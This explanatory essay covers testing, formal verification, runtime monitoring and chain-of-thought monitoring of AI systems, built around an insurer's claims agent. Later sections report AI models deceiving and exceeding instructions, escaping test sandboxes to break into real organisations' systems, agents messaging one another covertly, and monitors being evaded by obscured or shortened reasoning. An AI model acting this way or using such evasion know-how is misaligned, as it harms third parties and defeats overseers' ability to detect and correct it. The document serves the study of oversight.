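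A company can also release a system in stages. The insurer might first give a new agent 500 of its 10,000 daily claims and have handlers check every result before any payment. After six days without a mistake, the insurer would have 3,000 correct results on real claims instead of test cases, and could then expand the trial gradually. But those six days might not include a hailstorm or a rare unauthorised login.

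The insurer should also compare the agent's behaviour in the trial with its earlier test results, as the West Virginia researchers compared cars on the road and on rollers. If the agent made one mistake per thousand claims in testing and five in the trial, the tests were misleading, whatever the cause. The comparison works only if the insurer can detect mistakes equally well in both settings. This is feasible for invoice amounts, which handlers can check, but much harder for false statements that nobody has reason to question.

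### The model OpenAI held back

Bad test results can still influence a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and the other on reporting what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports the decision but objects to a private company being responsible for making it.

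Because OpenAI withheld the model, nobody can compare these results with its behaviour in public use. Some of the bad conduct might have been a response to the artificial test setting, in which case the model was safer than OpenAI thought. But OpenAI could justify a delay without a precise forecast, because it had evidence that the model could deceive and exceed its task, and that it did so more than the version already available. If awareness of being tested usually improves a model's conduct, a poor result is also harder to dismiss than a good one. By the same reasoning, a single unauthorised login during testing would be enough for the insurer to stop the release of its agent.

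## Written rules: proof before use and checks during use

When engineers can write a requirement exactly, they have two options besides testing. They can prove before a program goes into use that every possible run meets the requirement, or they can attach a runtime monitor that checks each actual run during use. Neither option requires the system to behave in use as it did in a test.

### Safety and liveness

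Computer scientists treat a run as a sequence of events, and a rule as a way of sorting all possible runs into good and bad ones. They distinguish two basic kinds of rule:

- **Safety property:** something bad never happens. Every bad run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make good.
- **Liveness property:** something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning has some continuation that makes the run good.

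"Never pay the same invoice twice" is a safety property, while "Every claim eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property. "Safety" is a technical term here, and a violation such as a double payment need not injure anyone.

A monitor can check only what has happened so far in a run. That is enough to detect a second payment, because nothing that happens later can undo the breach. But if the rule is that every claim eventually gets a decision, the monitor cannot report a breach even after a claim has waited three years, because the decision could still come tomorrow. It cannot confirm that the insurer obeys the rule either, because new claims keep arriving. The insurer can make breaches detectable by setting a deadline. "Every claim gets a decision within 30 days" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a breach on day 31.

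Even for a safety property, only a proof can confirm that the rule will always hold, because a monitor checks only the events so far and the next one might break the rule.

### A payment rule, event by event

Suppose the insurer has a rule for its larger claims: no payment above €5,000 without a named approver. A monitor can check this with a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events occur. Each claim needs three states: unapproved, approved and breached. Here is how the monitor would handle a claim for a €6,200 repair and a €1,500 hire car:

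| Event | State before | State after | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer opens a claim | None | Unapproved | None |
| The agent records the repair bill | Unapproved | Unapproved | None |
| A handler requests €1,500 for the hire car | Unapproved | Unapproved | Allows the payment |
| The handler requests €6,200 for the repair | Unapproved | Unapproved | Blocks the payment |
| A manager, Ms Okafor, approves the claim | Unapproved | Approved | Records her name |
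| The handler requests €6,200 again | Approved | Approved | Allows the payment |

The claim never enters the breached state because the monitor receives each request before the money moves. If the monitor only read the bank's records afterwards, the first €6,200 payment would put the claim in the breached state, and Ms Okafor's later approval would not change that.

A handler could still get around the rule by splitting the repair into two payments of €3,100, and the monitor would correctly allow both. The insurer could prevent this by applying the limit to the total paid on a claim. It should also accept approvals only from a manager's own login, because otherwise the agent could type in a manager's name.

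With the limit on the total, the insurer can prove that its payment program obeys the rule. The program makes a payment only if the claim has an approver or the new total would be at most €5,000. The proof shows that the following statement is always true:

the claim has an approver, or the total paid is at most €5,000

The rule holds for a new claim because the total is zero. Neither an approval nor a payment that meets the program's condition can make it false, so it stays true after any number of these events, in any order. If managers could also withdraw approvals, the proof would fail, and the insurer would have to restate the rule in terms of who had approved the claim at the time of each payment.

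The proof covers only this program. If an older program could still send money from the same account, it could break the rule, much as Knight Capital's disused function kept trading. A monitor on the account itself would catch payments from both programs.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Blocking a payment does little harm, but when a car or an aircraft rejects a bad command, something else has to control it. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha introduces the idea with a sorting problem. A company has a fast sorting program that it cannot prove correct and a slow one that it can. It lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always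 correct, even if the company replaces the fast program with a person.

Steering commands often have no such check, so Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. An untrusted controller proposes commands while a simple, trusted controller stands by. A switch rejects any command that might take the system beyond the range in which the trusted controller can keep it stable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

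The switch has to act before the system breaks the rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that break no rule yet from states in which the system can go on obeying the rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit it, but braking can no longer help. If v is the car's speed, a its braking rate and t the delay before the brakes act, its distance d from the wall must satisfy

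d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 35 metres to stop, 10 during the delay and 25 while braking. A switch that triggered only when the wall was 30 metres away would act too late.

This calculation uses nothing from inside the untrusted main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller. This greatly helps a company that replaces its AI model several times a year. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

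### Trials in the air

The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, this system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that earlier tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/p rule, these results rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 under similar conditions.

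A newer design blends the two controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The system repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre. It then combines the commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

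Here h is the smallest safety margin during the backup manoeuvre, and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. With a large margin, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

A human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace, but the measured acceleration exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The software kept the commands within the limit, but its model of how the aircraft responds to them was too simple. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the flights would have broken a strict rule of "never above 4 g". They suggest adding a margin or using a better model. Even if the 14 tests are counted as independent successes, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 19%,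 so the case for the design rests mainly on its mathematics.

The same aircraft, the X-62A, has also flown with learned controllers. The Air Current reports that an older safety system on board monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. In less than a year, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The AI flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety system lets the team update its AI agents and fly them again within hours. These flights show that engineers can test an unproven controller when a safety system can disconnect it, but the backup also included a skilled pilot.

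Similar limits can apply to a language model that controls a drone. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), the drone's server rejected a target 30 metres outside the permitted area, and the drone held its position and then landed. A script had sent the command, so this tested the barrier and not the model's judgement. The barrier would work the same way if the model had chosen the target.

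### Shields for learned controllers

A shield is a filter that removes unsafe actions from a learned controller's choices. Engineers can use it during training as well as afterwards, so the controller does not have to crash to learn. To build one, they start with the set of states that break the rule. They add every state in which no action is sure to avoid the set, and repeat until there are no more states to add. The shield then blocks any action that could lead into the final set.

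Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each move or pause uses one unit. It is four steps from the charger with five units left. A step towards the charger would leave four units for three steps, and a pause would leave four units for four steps, so the shield allows both. A step away would leave four units for five steps, so the shield blocks it. The robot can explore until it has just enough power to return. But if a pallet that isn't on the shield's map blocks the way, the robot may still run out of power.

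In the traditional Simplex design, the trusted backup controller keeps control once it has taken over, which is safe but can leave the more capable controller unused. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural controller while the system runs and can then hand control back to it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks at runtime, so a second neural network can serve as the backup.

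All these designs need a safe state that the system can reach. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its backup controller might fly it in circles. The designs also need variables that sensors can measure and a model good enough to predict what happens next. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), the rule is clear, but predicting a breach is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the test aircraft will respond. Finally, the trusted controller needs enough time to act, and the untrusted one must not be able to interfere with it.

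The insurer's payments meet these conditions because the insurer can hold a payment, read the amount and wait a day. Nobody can take back an email to a customer, so the insurer would have to check it before the agent sends it. But the insurer has no measurable variable for whether the wording is misleading.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can sometimes prove facts about a trained network itself. The most common one concerns small changes to a particular input. For an image x, a verifier tries to prove that

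class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

Testing cannot cover all these images, but a verifier can calculate with ranges. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. If each input can change by 0.1, the neuron's output always lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and the verifier passes this range to the next layer. If each can change by 0.2, the expression ranges from −0.2 to 1, so the neuron may be on or off, and the verifier may have to consider the two cases separately. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out large groups of combinations at once, but no known method can always do this quickly.

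Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues explained why in their 2017 paper *Reluplex*. They proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. One such puzzle asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a small piece of network can compute

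1 − max(0, c − a − b)

which is 0 only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the one case that breaks the condition. By joining many of these pieces, someone can turn the whole puzzle into a question about what a network can output. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle as well.

The result concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. One set of questions concerned 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of these questions once took days to settle, while the competition allowed about two minutes for each. Eleven teams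 took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. But only 18 questions concerned the largest one, and some other large networks had just two to five inputs, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check. The language model in the insurer's agent could have billions of parameters and take whole documents as input.

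Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give these results for image classifiers that researchers had trained with proofs in mind:

| Images | Permitted change per pixel, as a share of its range | Correct | Correct, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

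A proof in the last column covers tiny changes to one known picture. It does not show that the network will correctly classify a new picture, or the same object from another angle.

Another set of problems in the competition shows how a proof can miss the property people care about. It involved small networks that classify sentences, for instance to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers collected rewordings of a question and drew the smallest box around their numbers. The verifiers then had to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. But a new rewording might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

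Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers recorded 94 results from one leading verifier, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They eventually want every verifier to supply a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof takes so much work that it has long been limited to small, critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, or roughly half a working day per line, including the time spent building tools for it.

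AI models can now do much of this kind of work. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions, 98% of the winner's total, and the organisers list no incorrect results for it. This is evidence that verification tools take less work to build with AI, though the competition did not measure how much work it takes to prove ordinary software correct.

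People don't need to trust an AI that writes a proof, because a small program can check every step. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such a checker can be just a few hundred lines long. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, but it cannot detect that someone has proved the wrong statement. Even if an AI wrote a flawless proof of the insurer's original rule, a handler could still split the €6,200 payment in two. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove.

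### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this approach to powerful AI. A "guaranteed safe" system would have three parts. The world model would describe mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in that world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a driverless car, the world model would include other road users and the weather, and the specification would include traffic rules.

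They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence, and compare AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But modeling everyone who might talk to a chatbot is much harder than measuring the loads on a bridge and the strength of its steel, which engineers can do.

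They reply to this objection that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is proven safe in the model remains safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula usefully makes the uncertainty explicit, but a strong guarantee for an agent that works for weeks would require an extremely accurate model. Someone would also have to estimate ε, largely from observation and testing.

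Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. Yet the AI's own model might be a network that nobody can read or check. To model people, they suggest allowing for a range of behaviour and proving that the system meets its specification across all of it. If the range is too narrow, the proof will miss real behaviour, but if it includes pedestrians who jump out a metre in front of a car, no moving car can meet the specification.

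The main difficulty, though, is that words such as "harmful" and "fair" have no agreed formal definition. Suppose the insurer has two groups of 1,000 customers, each customer makes one claim, and 20 claims in the first group and 10 in the second are fraudulent. A perfect fraud model sends exactly those 30 claims to a handler. The model is fair if fairness means making no mistakes about either group, but unfair if it means referring both groups at the same rate. To equalise the rates, the insurer would have to refer honest customers or let frauds through. An engineer can write either definition exactly, but can't use mathematics to decide which one the insurer should use.

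Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could use a trained network to recognise harm, but the proof would cover only what the network recognises as harm. If the specification instead used a measurable substitute for harm, a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm.

Their best reply is that many valuable rules avoid such words. For example, they propose computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Some rules are also easier to state for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit one. The insurer could likewise prove limits on payments and logins without defining what it means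 to read an invoice correctly.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help people write better ones, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. AI could show the insurer's managers which customers each definition of fairness would affect, but the managers would still have to choose between the definitions.

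## Monitoring AI models and agents as they run

With an exact rule, such as a limit on payments, a monitor can report a definite breach. The insurer cannot write such a rule for misreading an invoice or misleading a customer. To catch failures like these, a monitor has to measure something that tends to accompany them and raise an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. Some of its alarms will be false, and it will miss some failures. Two figures describe how well it works:

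detection rate = failures that raise an alarm / all failures

false-alarm rate = harmless cases that raise an alarm / all harmless cases

A more sensitive threshold raises both figures, so neither means much without the other.

Companies monitor ordinary software mainly for crashes, delays and error messages. A trained model can fail without any of these, because it keeps returning valid-looking answers while their quality falls. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources from research and industry on how to detect such failures. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. No source covered a whole system from its incoming data to its effect on users.

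### Changed and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers use the word drift for a change over time in the data a system receives. To detect it, they sort inputs into categories and compare the recent share of each category with its share in an earlier period. One common measure is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. When the insurer's new travel policy raises the share of foreign invoices from 5% to 20%, the foreign invoices add 0.15 × ln 4, or 0.208, and the domestic ones add 0.026, for a total of 0.234. Many teams investigate anything above 0.1 or 0.2, so they would notice this change within a day.

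The index measures how much the inputs have changed, not how much harm results. If foreign invoices rose from 500 a day to 600 and stayed there, random variation could not explain the increase, since it is only about 22 invoices either way. But at the error rates assumed earlier, 2% for foreign invoices and 0.1% for domestic ones, the agent would make only two more mistakes a day. Errors can also rise without any drift in the inputs. If fraudsters learn to write claims that look like honest ones, the share of claims in each category stays the same, and the insurer finds out only when it learns which claims were fraudulent.

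A novelty detector examines one input at a time. The model converts each input into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far this list is from those of the training examples. Engineers can set the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold that, say, 1% of ordinary claims exceed, which gives about 100 flags a day. The detection rate depends on what the failures look like, so engineers can't set it. The detector would probably flag a claim for a damaged horse-drawn carriage, but not a forged invoice that closely resembles a real one. If a hailstorm leads to four thousand claims for dented cars, each claim looks ordinary, and only a drift detector would flag the increase.

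### Outputs and actions

The insurer can also count what its system produces, such as high fraud scores, payments or emails per claim. Text and sequences of actions are harder to count, so companies often have a second language model read them and rate how suspicious they are. A blocking monitor does this before an action takes effect, while an offline monitor reads the record afterwards and so can only limit further harm.

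In April 2026 Anthropic published results for an offline monitor that read its employees' work with the model Claude Mythos Preview:

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Tests in which an agent that reasoned in writing attempted a harmful side task | 97% |
| A harder set of harmful transcripts | 87% |
| The harder set, after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| The harder set, with 200,000 tokens of harmless work before and after | 32% |
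| Ordinary internal use | 1% |

Detection fell sharply when a harmful passage was in the middle of a long, otherwise harmless record. Anthropic considers the 32% result less typical of its own use, because it runs the monitor many times over a long transcript. The harder set also had only 20 cases, each run three times.

Researchers can calculate detection rates like these because they know which transcripts in their tests are harmful. In real use, a company can't calculate the rate because it doesn't know how many harmful transcripts its monitor missed. In a separate project, Anthropic had a model check about 1,600 transcripts from research agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic doesn't know how many attempts it missed, but is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the agents' attempts still tended to appear in their written reasoning.

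### Reading a model's reasoning

Most models that reason in writing use that text, called a chain of thought, as part of their computation. A model can do only a limited amount of work for each token it writes, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can read them too. When the insurer's agent opens an old email, the action looks harmless, but the agent's reasoning might show that it is looking for a password.

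In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues described monitoring a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, as a new but fragile opportunity. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for it to work. First, the model must write out its reasoning and need to do so to solve hard problems. Second, people must be able to read the text. Third, the text must reflect the computation behind the answer. Fourth, the monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in the text. Fifth, reading the text must catch more harmful behaviour than watching the model's actions alone.

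Even readable reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. A model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the hint changes the answer. A model may also benefit from the extra computation it does while writing, even if the text does not describe that computation. To detect this, researchers alter the text and check whether performance drops as it should if the model relies on what the text says. A model may also encode hidden information in its choice of words. If it does worse when researchers reword its reasoning without changing the meaning, the original wording carried information that a reader could not see.

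### Why written reasoning may become less useful

Korbak and colleagues thought the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning was fragile, partly because of how companies train models. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Developers can apply this pressure by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that configuration errors caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix this and other faults.

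A change in design could also reduce how much a model needs to write. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one, so it can do more of the work internally. Press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Astra is also better at shaping its reasoning on request, scoring 60.9% compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. Gizmodo reports that in one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write much less.

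OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that researchers had told the model to try. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but the company is now less able to check whether this behavior continues outside them.

Other companies report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview could. The companies use different tests, so these results do not show which model is easiest to monitor.

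Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured the effect of looping directly. They gave small models questions with and without a hint, and first calculated the smallest share of correct answers that must have depended on the hint:

R = (success rate with hint − success rate without hint) / success rate with hint

They then took the share of correct answers in which a monitor detected the model relying on the hint, divided it by R, and capped the result at 1. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. At least half of its successes depend on the hint, so R is 0.5. If the monitor detects this reliance in 30% of the successes, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

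In one test, Wang and colleagues told a model with 1.4 billion parameters to conceal its use of the hint. When they increased its loops from four to eight, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score stayed fairly stable on five other kinds of task. They found no evidence that looped models were generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. More capable models may need to write less, which would make them harder to monitor with or without loops.

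Customers have less to monitor when a developer gives them only summaries of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did in May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). If the insurer's agent ran on such a model, the insurer could monitor only as much of the agent's reasoning as the summaries included.

### Reading internal activity

A monitor can also use the model's internal activity, which does not depend on what the model writes. Researchers collect examples with and without some behaviour, such as deceptive and honest answers, and record the model's internal activity for each. They then train a small classifier, known as a probe, on the recordings. Like the simple claims model, the probe has one weight per input, but its inputs are the activities of the network's neurons. Running it takes little extra computation. The main difficulty is getting the examples. If all the deceptive answers are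 about money, the probe may learn to detect money instead of deception. And if nobody has collected examples of an agent borrowing a garage's password, a probe for deception may not detect it.

Such methods have so far helped only modestly to explain real incidents. When Anthropic investigated an attack by Claude Mythos 5 on real computers, internal activity gave weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure than its written statements implied. An alarm would need much clearer evidence. The insurer also could not build a probe without access to its model's weights.

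### Two hundred false alarms a day

Suppose the insurer's system mishandles 10 of its 10,000 daily claims. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore finds 9 of the 10 mishandled claims, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 good ones. Only 4% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of cases that are failures, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

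share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Rare failures make p small, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

The monitor is still useful. A handler who checked 209 random claims a day would find a mishandled one about once every five days, while checking the 209 flagged claims finds nine a day. At €20 a check, the insurer would pay about €460 to find each mishandled claim. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the mistakes cost.

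The insurer can change the numbers in several ways:

| Monitor | Mishandled claims found per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Less sensitive: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| First monitor plus a filter on its alarms | 7 | 10 | 42% |

The last row assumes that the filter removes 95% of false alarms and keeps 80% of real ones. These figures resemble Anthropic's April 2026 results for its internal monitor, whose second stage removed 95% of all flags and kept four of the five harmful transcripts that staff had inserted as a test. Five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate. The second stage also discarded alarms about two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted many computing jobs. This was probably because Anthropic had designed that stage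 to detect more dangerous behaviour.

False alarms are more common with agents, because one task can involve hundreds of actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of 100 actions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Engineers therefore often combine the evidence from many actions before they alert a person, but this delays the alert.

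### Reviewers and reaction time

An alarm prevents harm only if people can detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm happens. An overnight hold on payments would give them several hours to do this. Emails need a monitor that can block them before they are sent, and every false alarm would delay a customer's answer.

The base rate also affects the people who review alarms. If 4% of alarms are real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them without looking is right 96% of the time. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use too long. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers can also trust a machine too much, as did the undertrained staff who checked flagged recordings in the British visa scheme.

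Naveed and colleagues found that tools now largely automate detection, while people still do much of the investigation and response. The insurer should therefore measure how well its reviewers perform, as well as its monitor. It could insert a few claims it knows were mishandled into the daily queue, as Anthropic did with its five transcripts, and compare how many the handlers catch at the beginning and end of a shift.

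### Warnings that nobody recorded

Monitoring failed at different stages in several incidents in 2026. In some, the company had not recorded the warnings. In others, nobody noticed the evidence, or staff saw a warning but did not act on it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so the contractors' 133 million exchanges produced no flags for anyone to review. The raw transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to search them from the start.

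### The attacks that Anthropic found months later

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network and that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

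The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed them either. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but it generally reviewed only samples from such tests. It had already acknowledged in its April report that its internal monitor did not cover most evaluations.

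The first search also missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing the selected transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had to rely on a model, and the result depends on how reliably that model detects incidents.

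Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had described their targets as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the targets were real. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model admitted more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, whereas in the British institute's replays it had continued even then. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

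One of Anthropic's monitors made the same mistake. The company ran two monitors on the records of the three incidents. One was the blocking monitor from its programming agent, Claude Code. The other was an offline monitor that reads reasoning as well as actions:

| Model | Actions the blocking monitor would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
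| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model noticed and described the harm |

The offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, no more than an earlier version had flagged in ordinary internal use. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. The reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated the attack as permitted. For the internal research model, however, it was the reasoning that revealed the harm. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, then investigate any disagreement, though this would also produce more false alarms.

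Anthropic's specialised filters for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents. But they also react to legitimate security exercises, so the company leaves them off in such tests. It has since built a narrower monitor that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

### The alarms that OpenAI did not act on

The escape that prompted Anthropic's search happened during tests of whether OpenAI's models could write working attacks on flawed software. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents in these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. In May, they had already begun leaving messages for one another on an internal software service. An internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access.

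| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the software service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
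| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

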